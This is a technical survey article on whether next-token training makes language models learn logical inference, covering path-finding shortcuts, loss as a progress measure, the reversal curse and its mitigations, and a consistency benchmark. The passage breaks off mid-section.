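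A logician would treat combining two premises as a single capacity, but the network learned to do it for only one of the two ways the premises were arranged. The difference comes from the order of the network's layers.

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, applied the method to facts from Wikipedia, most of which appear in too few conclusions for grokking to occur. They added synthetic facts and conclusions to raise the ratio of conclusions to facts, and reached 95% to 100% accuracy on a set of two-step questions. Even false additions could help, apparently because a model cannot rely on memorised facts if they keep varying. Ma and colleagues cite another result, in which sentences that map each entity to itself let a model chain two facts after training only on single ones. They apply the same technique to questions that ask for a fact in reverse.

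### The path that training misses

In the examples so far, the models learned something that the loss did not require. Bachmann and Nagarajan found the opposite, a task in which the right rule has the lowest loss but training does not find it.

The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several arms run outwards from a start node. The model reads all the connections in random order, then the start and the goal, and must write out the arm that leads to the goal. In an example from Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, the start is 29 and the goal is 2. The four arms shown are

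- 29, 12, 6, 59, 2
- 29, 25, 26, 47, 9
- 29, 17, 38, 58, 34
- 29, 46, 55, 23, 52

but the model sees them only as a jumble of pairs such as "12 6" and "59 2". The only decision is which node comes after 29. To make it, one starts from the goal and works backwards: 2 comes after 59, 59 after 6, 6 after 12, and 12 is next to the start.

During training the context is always the real text, so it already contains the correct 12 when the model predicts 6. The model can find the pair that begins with 12 and copy the other number. It can get 59 and then 2 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading involuntary cues from its trainer. The cheat fails only at the first node after the start, because four pairs begin with 29.

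A model that guesses the first node and uses the shortcut for the other three has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, at the first node and almost none at the rest. Its average loss is 0.35 nats per token, and working backwards would reduce this to zero. The rule therefore has a lower loss than the shortcut. But once the model has the shortcut, it learns nothing more from the later nodes, and it would have to discover the whole backward search from whether it got the first node right. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that both a Transformer and Mamba, which has a different architecture, failed in this way on new graphs of the same kind they had trained on. When such a model generates a path on its own, it picks an arm at random, follows it correctly, and usually ends at the wrong node.

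A later check cannot rescue a model of this kind, because the model has not learned a better way to choose the first node. This makes the failure worse than the build-up of small errors over a long answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens wherever a writer must decide a later step before an earlier one, as in story-writing. Proofs would be another example. Each line of a finished proof often follows easily from the lines above it, but the author chose the first lines with the end in view. A model trained on such text could therefore learn to continue proofs well but still begin them badly.

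They also found a partial fix, which is to make the model predict several nodes at once without seeing the correct earlier ones. The model then cannot use the shortcut, and in some settings it learned the task.

Frydenlund disputes the conclusion. He confirmed the failure, even on graphs of only nine nodes with models trained on 100 million examples, but small changes to the task removed it. In one, he kept the connections of each arm in their proper order but still mixed the arms together, and the models could learn the task with ordinary next-token training. In another, he hid some of the correct earlier nodes during training or replaced them with random ones. In a third, the model had to predict at each step which nodes were still to come, in any order.

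He argues that the original task gives the model too much help in the wrong place. If 12 is hidden when the model has to predict 6, the model must work backwards from 2 through 59, which is part of the search it needs for the first node. Partial problems like this let it learn the search in pieces, but the original task has none. That task is hard because it has been reduced to a single decision, which is also what makes it a neat test. He also argues that preventing the cheat is unnecessary if the model can learn the parts in some other way.

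In most of these variants, the model succeeded less often as the arms became longer or more numerous, and Frydenlund found no method that prevented this. Some of his remedies also change what the model sees or predicts, so not all of them show that plain next-token training can work. But the reordered version leaves the training method unchanged, and its success is enough to refute a general claim that next-token training cannot teach a model to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan's narrower finding, that a model can settle on a shortcut although a better rule would lower its loss, still holds. How often this happens with real text depends on whether the text also contains easier versions of the same problem, as mathematical writing probably does in its many short proofs and worked exercises.

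### Training on every token or only on the answer

Training only on answers might avoid the shortcuts that a model can learn from correct earlier tokens. In *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training*, Lin, Zhang and Xu (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter network, the size of the smallest GPT-2, from scratch on reasoning problems. They computed the loss on every token of the problem and answer in one version, and on the answer alone in the other.

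Their main test was PrOntoQA, a set of artificial problems that list some facts and rules and then ask whether a statement is true or false. Much of each problem is arbitrary, so much of the training for the version that predicts every token goes to tokens nobody could predict. That version learned more slowly but reached 100% accuracy, while the answer-only version stopped at about 80% (guessing gives 50%). On one-step problems with questions that did not occur in training, the every-token version scored close to 100% and the answer-only version about 70%.

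Lin and colleagues also built a test in which the same question has opposite answers depending on the facts. For example, "Lily is shy" might be true in all the training problems and false in the test problems. The answer-only version did well at first, then began to memorise which answer went with which question and stopped following the rule. The other version stayed close to 100% for much longer.

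Another experiment used four operations on numbers: A adds 5, B adds 1, C subtracts 2 and D subtracts 8. Lin and colleagues trained networks only on pairs, such as AB, which adds 6. They left out DC and falsified CD, so that it subtracted 6 instead of 10. A network that has learned the four operations will treat CD as an exception and subtract 10 for DC, while one in which the false example has distorted what it learned about C and D will give a different answer. Training on all tokens favoured the first solution, especially in deeper networks.

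They attribute the advantage to noise from the unpredictable tokens, which keeps disturbing the weights and makes it harder to settle into a fit that depends on precise details of the training set. This also suggests why the extra tokens help here but hurt in the path task, where a trick unrelated to the decision made them easy to predict. No such trick works for most of the extra tokens in PrOntoQA.

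The advantage has limits. Both versions struggled with two-step problems about unfamiliar questions, so neither had learned a rule that it could apply repeatedly to new material. The advantage shrank or disappeared on ordinary text classification. Lin and colleagues also found almost no advantage when they trained a model that was already pre-trained, and they recommend the answer-only loss for that stage. Still, their results indicate that giving every token equal weight can lead to a better rule, even though it dilutes the signal from the answer.

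### The compression argument

In the best-known argument that prediction leads to inference, Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, uses the example of a detective novel. To predict the murderer's name on the last page, a reader has to have understood the book. DoNews' *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026), a Chinese article on the loss as a yardstick, recounts the argument, which does not involve gradient descent.

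The general version of the argument starts from the link between loss and file size, which SyFI's *Meet LLMc* (2025) traces to Shannon's source coding theorem. It holds that compressing data well requires finding what generates it. DoNews gives the example of Tycho Brahe's planetary tables, which Kepler reduced to three laws and Newton to one law of gravitation. According to this argument, a model first learns spelling, grammar and stock phrases, because they reduce the file size most. Further reductions must then come from predicting tokens that depend on facts, calculation and logical inference, so a model that keeps improving must eventually learn those too.

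This is hard to fault as a claim about the best possible predictor, at least for text in which the reasoning is correct. It applies less well to a model that is merely very good. Suppose a novel of 100,000 tokens has six suspects. Knowing the murderer instead of guessing reduces the total loss by ln 6, or 1.79 nats, which averages 0.000018 nats per token. A model can also get part of that reduction without following the clues, by learning that the murderer is seldom the first suspect. As long as such habits of the genre are easier to learn than detection, there is reason to expect training to find them first.

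Proofs have a similar weakness, because the last line of a textbook proof usually repeats the theorem stated at the top of the page, and a model can predict it by copying. The steps in between are a better test, and there are many more of them. Each correctly predicted step lowers the model's loss a little, so over millions of proofs, a rule that covers all the steps lowers it far more than the solution to one novel does.

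Compression also favours short rules only if the length of the rule counts. Kepler's laws are a good summary of Brahe's tables because they are short. If only the length of the compressed tables counted, a "law" could simply contain the tables. The training loss likewise has no term for the size or complexity of the model, so something else has to favour short rules over long lists. The implicit bias towards small weights or a small nuclear norm can do this. The compression argument therefore depends on the results about gradient descent and has the same exceptions. As the path task shows, training can fail to reach a better compression even when one exists.

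A model can also be capable without a low loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, points out that a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be arbitrarily capable.

### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki relies on the compression argument when he proposes the loss as a common measure of progress. OpenAI's figures are the best public record of what has accompanied a falling loss. According to DoNews, the loss was about 0.99 nats for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It fell by only 0.025 from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, then by 0.110 between February and November 2026. With a base model at about 0.76, OpenAI began to make breakthroughs on open problems in mathematics.

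The models that solved those problems had also had post-training, which can matter a lot. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 have roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards good answers. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but did worse on many tests. According to DoNews, Pachocki acknowledges that writing out intermediate steps makes a model much more capable without lowering its loss.

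Ivanov measured this for models whose weights are public. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their scores on a general capability index to the base model's loss and the release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best open models improved overall. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, so the loss is informative but does not capture much of recent progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, and takes a similar view. He calls the loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, and stresses that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

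Some commentators have questioned the sudden change of pace that Cotra and Denain measured. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Losses per token are not comparable if the tokens differ, though this would affect the older part of the curve more than the steep drop in 2026. In the forum post *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then caught up all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that newer models train on more code, which would improve their results on a test made of code. Ivanov's results weaken this objection for open models, since he got much the same answer with web text as with code.

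Even if we take the whole drop at face value, the loss is an average over every kind of token. A fall of 0.110 nats means that the models now give the actual next token about 12% more probability, on a geometric average. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on an inference, and a model goes from guessing evenly between two options to being certain of the right one at each of those tokens. The loss would fall by 0.007 nats, a sixteenth of the drop OpenAI recorded. The drop is therefore big enough to include a large improvement in logic, but better knowledge of OpenAI's function names and formatting could produce the same figure.

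Code is at least a favourable place to look. A program that defines a variable as a list and later treats it as a number will usually fail, so programmers keep later lines consistent with earlier ones more strictly than most writers do. A model that tracks what earlier lines imply will predict code better. The published average losses do not separate the tokens that depend on this tracking from the rest, and nobody has found a way to infer particular abilities from the overall loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said when the record appeared that no one had predicted which abilities would emerge at which loss. Pachocki expects new abilities to emerge at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but, DoNews reports, does not know what they will be.

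## Facts learned in one direction and asked for in the other

An average loss does not show which implications a model has learned, so researchers test particular ones. They have most closely studied simple reversals, such as the step from "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" to "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne." In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on the first sentence could not complete the second.

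### Invented celebrities and real ones

Berglund, Tong and colleagues made up the people and their works, so no model could have read about them before. One group of 30 facts always put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of"), and another 30 always put the description first. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the models a chance to learn that such facts are reversible. Every fact came in 30 paraphrases per order. The researchers continued the training of GPT-3 base models on these documents and then asked about the facts in new wordings. These are the results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters:

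| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is partly an effect of the scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

A model could give the wrong answer and still assign the correct name a higher probability than other names, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name after a description with that of a random name from the same set. They found no significant difference in 12 training runs with four sizes of model. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for a random one. Other training settings, another model family, a question-and-answer format and a dataset of 40,000 documents did not help either.

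The same models reversed facts easily when the fact was in the prompt. Each prompt gave three worked examples, then a statement in one order and a question in the other. GPT-3 models of four sizes scored 100% in seven of eight tests, and the smallest, with 350 million parameters, scored 96.7% in the eighth. In Højer's condition of inferential invariance, the premises are in the context, so these models came close to meeting it for this rule, although they failed when the premise was stored only in their weights.

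The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people. When asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it answered 79% of the questions correctly, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the celebrity in 33% of those pairs. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, so the gap is larger than it looks when the two percentages are quoted side by side, as they often are.

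This second test is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. Its post-training may also have made it less likely to discuss private individuals, although base models from the Llama family had a similar gap. Berglund and colleagues cite independent work by Grosse and others, who estimated how much each training document affects a given answer in models with up to 52 billion parameters. Documents that mention the two items in the same order as the question had far more influence than documents that reverse it. The same was true of translation between English and Mandarin.

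### True sentences and likely sentences

One objection is that a language model predicts what people write, and being true doesn't make a sentence likely to be written. Hardly anyone writes about Mary Lee Pfeiffer, for example. Berglund and colleagues partly agree, since a model might have inferred "B is A" and still not write it. Tests of its output therefore can't directly settle what it has inferred.

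The objection holds for the probability of a whole sentence, but in the test the model is given the description and has to produce only the name. Suppose one text in a billion contains the words "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is". By the chain rule, this rarity lowers the probability of those words, but not of what follows given them. Someone who has begun the sentence will most likely finish it with the composer's name.

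Berglund and colleagues add a reply that assumes only that writers vary the order in which they mention things, often within one document. A corpus that pairs a name with a description in one order is then more likely to contain that pair in the other order than to contain a random pair. A good predictor should therefore give the correct name at least a slightly higher probability than a random name, but the GPT-3 models did not. They fell short of an ideal predictor of the same writers' text, as well as of logic.

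The reversal curse concerns identities and pairs of inverse relations, such as parent and child. Not every statement can be reversed. "John is tall" does not lead to "tall is John", and "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice. Even when a statement can be reversed, the reverse question may have several right answers. A parent can have more than one child, which is why GPT-4 had ten attempts at each name.

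People also find some things harder to recall backwards, such as the alphabet. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark as the one they found in language models, where learning a fact in one order did not help at all with recalling it in the other.

### A separate weight for each direction

When a model is trained on "A is B", the update depends on how well the model predicted B from A, not on whether it will ever have to predict A from B. Berglund and colleagues suggested this as the cause of the reversal curse, and Zhu, Huang and colleagues proved it for some simple models in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024).

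The simplest one reads a single token and predicts the next. Each token is a list of numbers, x for the token read and y for a candidate answer, and the score of y after x is

score(y | x) = xᵀ Θ y

where Θ is a square table of weights. Suppose the lists are one-hot, which means that each token has a 1 in its own position and zeros everywhere else. The multiplication then picks out a single entry of the table, so the score of token j after token i is Θ[i, j], and the score of i after j is Θ[j, i]. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss for the training pair (i, j) gives the direction in which gradient descent moves each entry of row i:

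change in Θ[i, k] ∝ (1 if k = j, otherwise 0) − q(k | i)

Training on this pair raises the entry for the correct token and lowers the other entries in the row. The loss for this pair depends on no other row, so Θ[j, i] does not change.

Suppose Ann wrote *Atlas* and Ben wrote *Bells*. The training data contain "Ann *Atlas*", "Ben *Bells*" and "*Bells* Ben", and all weights start at zero. After some training, the table could look like this:

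| Token read | Ann | Ben | *Atlas* | *Bells* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| *Bells* | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| *Atlas* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gives *Atlas* a probability of 0.95 after "Ann", but it gives each of the four tokens a probability of 1/4 after *Atlas*. Training on Ben and *Bells* in both directions changes only the rows for Ben and *Bells*, so the row for *Atlas* stays the same. Training on a thousand more author-book pairs in both orders would not change it either.

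The result is unsurprising for this toy model, which is a lookup table with one row for each context. Zhu and colleagues show that it also holds in more realistic settings. It holds approximately when tokens are represented by random lists of numbers, provided the lists are long enough that different tokens barely overlap. Under some assumptions, it also holds for a one-layer Transformer trained on three-token sentences that consist of an entity, a relation and another entity. As training continues, the probability of the correct answer approaches 1 in the trained direction, but in the other direction it never exceeds 1/M, the chance of guessing correctly at random from a vocabulary of M tokens.

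They then trained a 24-layer network with the GPT-2 architecture and a vocabulary of 800 tokens. The training data contained 140 pairs in both directions and another 60 in one direction only. For those 60, the probability the network assigned to the right answer in the missing direction stayed at or below chance.

The same reasoning covers conclusions that combine two facts. Suppose a model trains separately on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C", and is then asked what A leads to indirectly. To answer without intermediate steps, the one-layer model needs a large weight from A to C, but training on these sentences raises only the weights from A to B and from B to C. Zhu and colleagues prove that the probability of C again never exceeds 1/M, even though the model has learned both facts almost perfectly. If the model writes down B first, it can then predict C from B, which is one reason why a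 chain of thought helps.

Identity is symmetric and transitive: if A equals B then B equals A, and if B also equals C then A equals C. The trained weights have neither property, but the failure of transitivity depends on the model having a single layer. In the grokking experiments, deeper networks learned to chain two stored facts after very long training on text that contained many chained conclusions.

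Developers could in principle change the loss instead, but Zhu and colleagues warn that treating both directions alike would also teach a model to write "tall is John". They consider it impractical to add a separate constraint for every pair of inverse relations because there are so many.

### One text and many orders of prediction

The chain rule works in any order. For a text of two tokens,

P(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) = P(x₂) · P(x₁ | x₂)

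and a text of n tokens has n! such products, all equal. Ordinary training fits only the factors that run from left to right. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, argue that the reversal curse is one case of a wider problem, which is that a model can be accurate for one order of prediction and poor for another. They call this the factorization curse.

A left-to-right model does implicitly contain the other factors. Suppose there are 30 equally common names, and the model gives the words "is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" a probability of 0.9 after the right name and 0.003 after each of the other 29. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the right name stood in front of those words is

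0.9 / (0.9 + 29 × 0.003) = 0.91

So anyone can recover the composer's name from the model by trying every name in front of the description. The information is in the weights, but the model does not try every name when asked the question.

Probability theory does not require a model that has learned a fact in one direction to produce it in the other. The chain rule connects different ways of calculating the probability of one text. "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" and "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" are different texts, and a distribution over strings can give them unrelated probabilities. But the two sentences mean the same thing, so the coherence conditions on degrees of belief require the same degree of belief in both.

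Kitouni and colleagues compared training methods on an artificial task. The data consisted of key-value pairs, with each key and each value two tokens long, and questions in both directions about some of the pairs. They tested on the remaining questions.

| Training method | Value from key | Key from value |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 100% | 0% |
| Left to right, on each text and its token-by-token reversal | 100% | 0% |
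| Filling in blanks, with a fixed share of tokens hidden | 21% | 22% |
| Filling in blanks, with the share varying from none to all | 100% | 100% |

Reversing every token in the training text fails because it also reverses the names. "Uriah Hawthorne, *Abyssal Melodies*" becomes "Melodies Abyssal, Hawthorne Uriah", but a question about the composer gives names in their usual order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, therefore reversed the text but kept names and other chosen phrases whole. They trained models on both the original and the reversed text, and these models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. They argue that even trillions of tokens of ordinary text would not be enough because of Zipf's law. A few things come up extremely often and most come up rarely, so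 the corpus may never mention a given fact in the other order.

Reversing text while keeping names whole can also make a model confuse the direction of a relation. Kitouni and colleagues built chains in which A is related to B and B to C, but not the other way round. When they reversed the order of the names without marking the reversed text, the model gave the wrong neighbour of B 44% of the time. Marking the reversed text reduced this to zero. A model trained to fill in blanks, with the proportion of blanks varied, also learned the one-way relations correctly.

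Predicting earlier text from later text may simply be harder. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* by training a separate network for each token order. They first proved that a correct distribution has the same perplexity in every order. Each factor in the chain rule is the probability of a longer set of tokens divided by that of a shorter one, so multiplying the factors cancels everything except the probability of the whole text.

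Luo and colleagues then trained 27 GPT-2 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, nine with the text running forwards, nine backwards, and nine in one fixed shuffled order. The forward and backward models had nearly the same perplexity on each new text, with correlations above 0.99. The forward models were consistently a little better, and the gap widened with model size. The average gap was 0.19 times its standard deviation across texts in the smallest models and 0.67 times in the largest. The models trained on shuffled text were worse than either by more than two standard deviations. Luo and colleagues attribute this to attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer draws on earlier tokens. Attention tends to give more weight to nearby tokens, and shuffling separates words that belong together.

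Some earlier comparisons of forward and backward models mistakenly compared losses over different tokens. Without a marker at the start of the text, a forward model never has to predict the first token and a backward model never has to predict the last. Luo and colleagues corrected this. Each of their models learned only one order, so the experiment does not test whether one model can answer in both. But it makes it unlikely that the reversal curse occurs because networks have trouble learning to predict a name from the words after it. A network trained to do this can learn it almost as well as predicting those words from the name.

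Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues that the next-token loss has no preferred direction, because a corpus and its mirror image pose the same training problem apart from a relabelling of tokens and positions. The paper suggests that this symmetry partly explains the reversal curse, but the connection is doubtful. The symmetry is between training runs on two corpora, while the curse concerns two sentences about one fact in a single run, where the model learns whichever direction the text uses.

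### Training that asks for the first name

If a lack of practice is the cause, a training method that sometimes hides the first name and has the model predict it should help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) provides early evidence. GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

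Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, isolated the part of such training that matters. They used BERT, which reads text in both directions and fills in blanks, and Gemma 3, an ordinary left-to-right model. Each training example for Gemma was a sentence with blanks followed by the complete sentence, and the loss covered only the complete sentence. For one other dataset, they trained small networks from scratch. During training, every model saw many facts in both directions but saw the test facts in only one.

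| Dataset | Filling in blanks | Left to right, with a blanked copy first | Same methods, first entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Without blanks, left-to-right training scored close to 0%. The right-hand column shows that even with blanks, a model that never has to predict the first entity in the training sentence cannot produce that entity in answer to the reverse question.

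The middle column matters most for the argument about next-token prediction. Gemma still predicted one token at a time and minimised cross-entropy. But when the blank covered the first name, the description was already in the context, so the model had to predict the name from the description. Training with this loss can therefore teach a model to reverse facts if the text is arranged so that the model has to predict them in that direction.

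Coda-Forno and colleagues then tested whether the successful models stored the two directions as one piece of knowledge. They compared a model's internal state when it was about to produce B from A with its state when it was about to produce A from B, and found that the two were far apart. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse. In the left-to-right model, the classifier could not distinguish this step from a step to an unrelated fact. In the blank-filling model, it could not distinguish it from a step to another fact about the same entity. This suggests that the models stored each fact twice, once for each direction, although a nonlinear link that the classifier could not detect remains possible.

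On this reading, training turns each sentence into practice for both questions, and the models learn both answers rather than deriving one sentence from the other.

Learning to fill the blank in "____ is B" still has to carry over to finishing "B is ____", which is a different task even though the answer to both is A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains this carry-over for masked diffusion models, which generate text by starting from blanks and filling them in any order. Earlier studies had found that these models are less prone to the reversal curse.

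In a one-layer version, the amount that a visible token B adds to the score of A is

α · Y[A, B]

Y[A, B] is a stored weight that measures how strongly B suggests A. The attention weight α measures how much the prediction at the blank draws on B, and it depends on the positions of both. In many current models, position affects only α, so the same Y[A, B] applies whether the blank comes before or after B. Training a model to predict Ann when that name is hidden in "Ann *Atlas*" raises Y[Ann, *Atlas*], which left-to-right training left at zero. The model can then use this weight to answer a question that begins with *Atlas*, as long as α is large enough with *Atlas* in its new position.

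Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital, then tested whether the models could predict the lowercase letter after the capital. The masked diffusion model was right 34% to 56% of the time, depending on sequence length, and a left-to-right model was never right. In another test, they varied only how the model represents position. For sequences of ten tokens, accuracy on the reversed order was 11.5% when position was mixed into the stored information, 43.1% with the method that most large models use, and 99.8% with a method that only raises or lowers attention according to distance. The data and the loss stayed the same, so this is another case in which the architecture determined whether a model made an inference. The larger diffusion model LLaDA behaved similarly. As it trained on facts about parents and children stated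 in one direction, its probability for the correct reverse answer rose steadily but stayed below its probability for the forward answer.

A score of 99.8% does not necessarily show better logic, because a model that ignores order would reverse "Alice likes Bob" as readily as "Alice is married to Bob". Jeon and colleagues say that their theory does not cover how a model learns which relations are inverses, or when reversal does harm. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent analyses in which these models still fail on some reversals. The proposed reasons include names that are split into several tokens and questions that share too little of the model's internal representation.

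### Left-to-right models that learn to reverse

Ma and colleagues wanted to keep ordinary left-to-right training and add no reversed facts. They began with the one-layer Transformer that had inferred Mike's language, in which the output and value matrices are separate. Zhu and colleagues had merged those matrices, so their proof did not cover this case. Ma and colleagues proved that the separate version also has the reversal curse. If it is trained only on sentences like "Alice's husband is Bob" and then asked for Bob's wife, it gives every wife the same score.

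The proof comes out differently if the training text also contains sentences that map each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They call these sentences an identity bridge. Leaving out the weights for the relations, the table for one couple is

| | After "Alice" | After "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "Alice" | 1 | x |
| Score of "Bob" | 1 | 1 |

The two identity sentences give the 1s where a name leads to itself, and the sentence about Alice's husband gives the third. Swapping the rows turns this into the earlier table with a gap for Mike's language, and the same bias towards a small nuclear norm fills the gap with x = 1. The word "wife" then only has to favor Alice over Bob. Without the identity sentences, only one entry has to be large, and the bias leaves the rest at zero. The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the opposite of "husband", which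 is a large part of what a person would use to answer the question.

Ma and colleagues then tried the method on a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, using 100 randomly matched couples. Sentences of the form "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. The model never learned to reverse the facts, and in about 60% of cases it copied the name from the question and answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. A reworded version did work, with three kinds of training example:

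- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

With these, the model correctly named the wife of about half the husbands, compared with almost none when it trained on the forward facts alone. It did about as well with parents and children.

No training sentence mentions Bob's wife. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" doesn't identify Alice's husband, so the model has to infer the answer from separate sentences by substituting "Bob" for "Alice's husband". But the added sentence also states, for every person, that "wife" reverses "husband", and it makes Alice's name something the model has to predict. The second effect fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that reversal fails if the first entity is never an answer.

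The result is also fragile. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. It also depended on weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small during training. Accuracy was 12% with weight decay at 0.15, peaked at 55% at 0.30 and fell to 33% at 0.45.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the reversal curse to how a Transformer represents the people and things that names refer to. They represented each person as a single unit instead of a name made of tokens, and trained standard Transformers with the ordinary loss on six pairs of inverse relations. The networks saw both directions for one set of people and only one direction for another. On the missing direction, they reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes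 first and 0.5 if it always comes second. When Wang and Sun replaced the units with two-token names, accuracy dropped to 0.0%, regardless of network depth.

Even Wang and Sun's one-layer networks succeeded with single units, despite an apparent conflict with the theorem of Zhu and colleagues. The theorem treats the merged weights as a table whose entries training adjusts directly. In Wang and Sun's networks, training also adjusts the list of numbers that represents each person, and every fact about that person uses the same list. These networks also trained on far more data. The sets of people seen in both directions ranged from 2,500 to 100,000, compared with 140 pairs in the 24-layer experiment, and training ran for three million steps.

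Wang and Sun suggest two reasons why names cause trouble, and relate both to the binding problem in cognitive science, which is how a brain or network combines scattered information into one concept. The first is that a Transformer may represent the same person inconsistently. It forms one representation of the person in its lower layers when it reads the name, and another in its upper layers when it is about to write the name. If the two don't match, the network can't use what it learned about Bob as an answer when Bob is in the question.

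The second reason is entanglement between people whose names overlap. Suppose the network builds its representations a and b of two people from the same set of vectors vᵢ, with strengths αᵢ for one and βᵢ for the other, so that a = Σ αᵢvᵢ and b = Σ βᵢvᵢ. Let gₐ and g_b be the gradients of the loss for the two representations. If the strengths stay fixed, a training step of size η changes a by

Δa = −η (Σ αᵢ²) gₐ − η (Σ αᵢβᵢ) g_b

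The last part is a correction meant for the other person. It is zero only if the two names activate separate parts of the network. If Σ αᵢ² is 1 and Σ αᵢβᵢ is 0.5, half of every correction to b is also added to a, so learning something about Mary Stone changes what the network has stored about Mary Smith.

To test the first idea, Wang and Sun made the network predict its own internal representation of the next person instead of the tokens of the name. Reversal then worked fairly well, but less so in deeper networks and when more people shared a first or last name. When each shared name belonged to 20 people, some of the deeper networks scored close to zero. Adding a memory layer that stores each name separately improved the results greatly. The same layer did not help networks that still predicted names token by token, so Wang and Sun regard inconsistency as the main obstacle.

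They acknowledge that these designs are far from a general solution. The designers had to know where the network would represent a person, and the memory layer relies on each name belonging to exactly one person.

Some reasoning also depends on reversing stored facts. Suppose a model has learned that X equals 5, that Y equals 3 and that X plus Y equals Z. It can add 5 and 3, but to learn that Z equals 8 it has to attach the result to Z, which Wang and Sun point out is a reversal. Their modified network could do this repeatedly, using each new value to help work out the next. On problems with about 400 to 6,500 facts, it did better from memory than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of early 2025, did with all the facts in the prompt. Standard Transformers that had to rely on memory failed at every problem size.

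## How consistently current models answer equivalent questions

A model can usually reverse a fact in its prompt, so the reversal curse is mainly a problem of recalling what it learned in training. Researchers can remove the need for recall by putting every premise in the question and changing only the wording. A model with transformation invariance would give the same answer to every version.

### One question in five wordings

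Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built a test called CRTBench. It contains 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reworded versions. One family has the premises "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" and "It is raining", and its base question is "Is the ground wet?"

| Change | What it does to this family | Correct answer |
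|---|---|---|
| Contrapositive | First premise becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" | Yes |
| Double negation | Question becomes "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" | Yes |
| Negation flip | Question becomes "Is the ground not wet?" | No |
| Passive voice | Question becomes "Is the ground made wet?" | Yes |

Some families instead rewrite "and", "or" and "not" using De Morgan's laws, which turn "not both" into "at least one is not". Others rewrite quantifiers, such as "all" and "some". The families fall into seven categories of 50 each, and the model must answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". Base accuracy is the share of base questions the model gets right. Family consistency is the share of families in which it gets all five questions right.

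Each of the last three columns below gives the share of families in which a model got both the base question and that column's version of it right. "High" means the model was set to work through many intermediate steps before answering.

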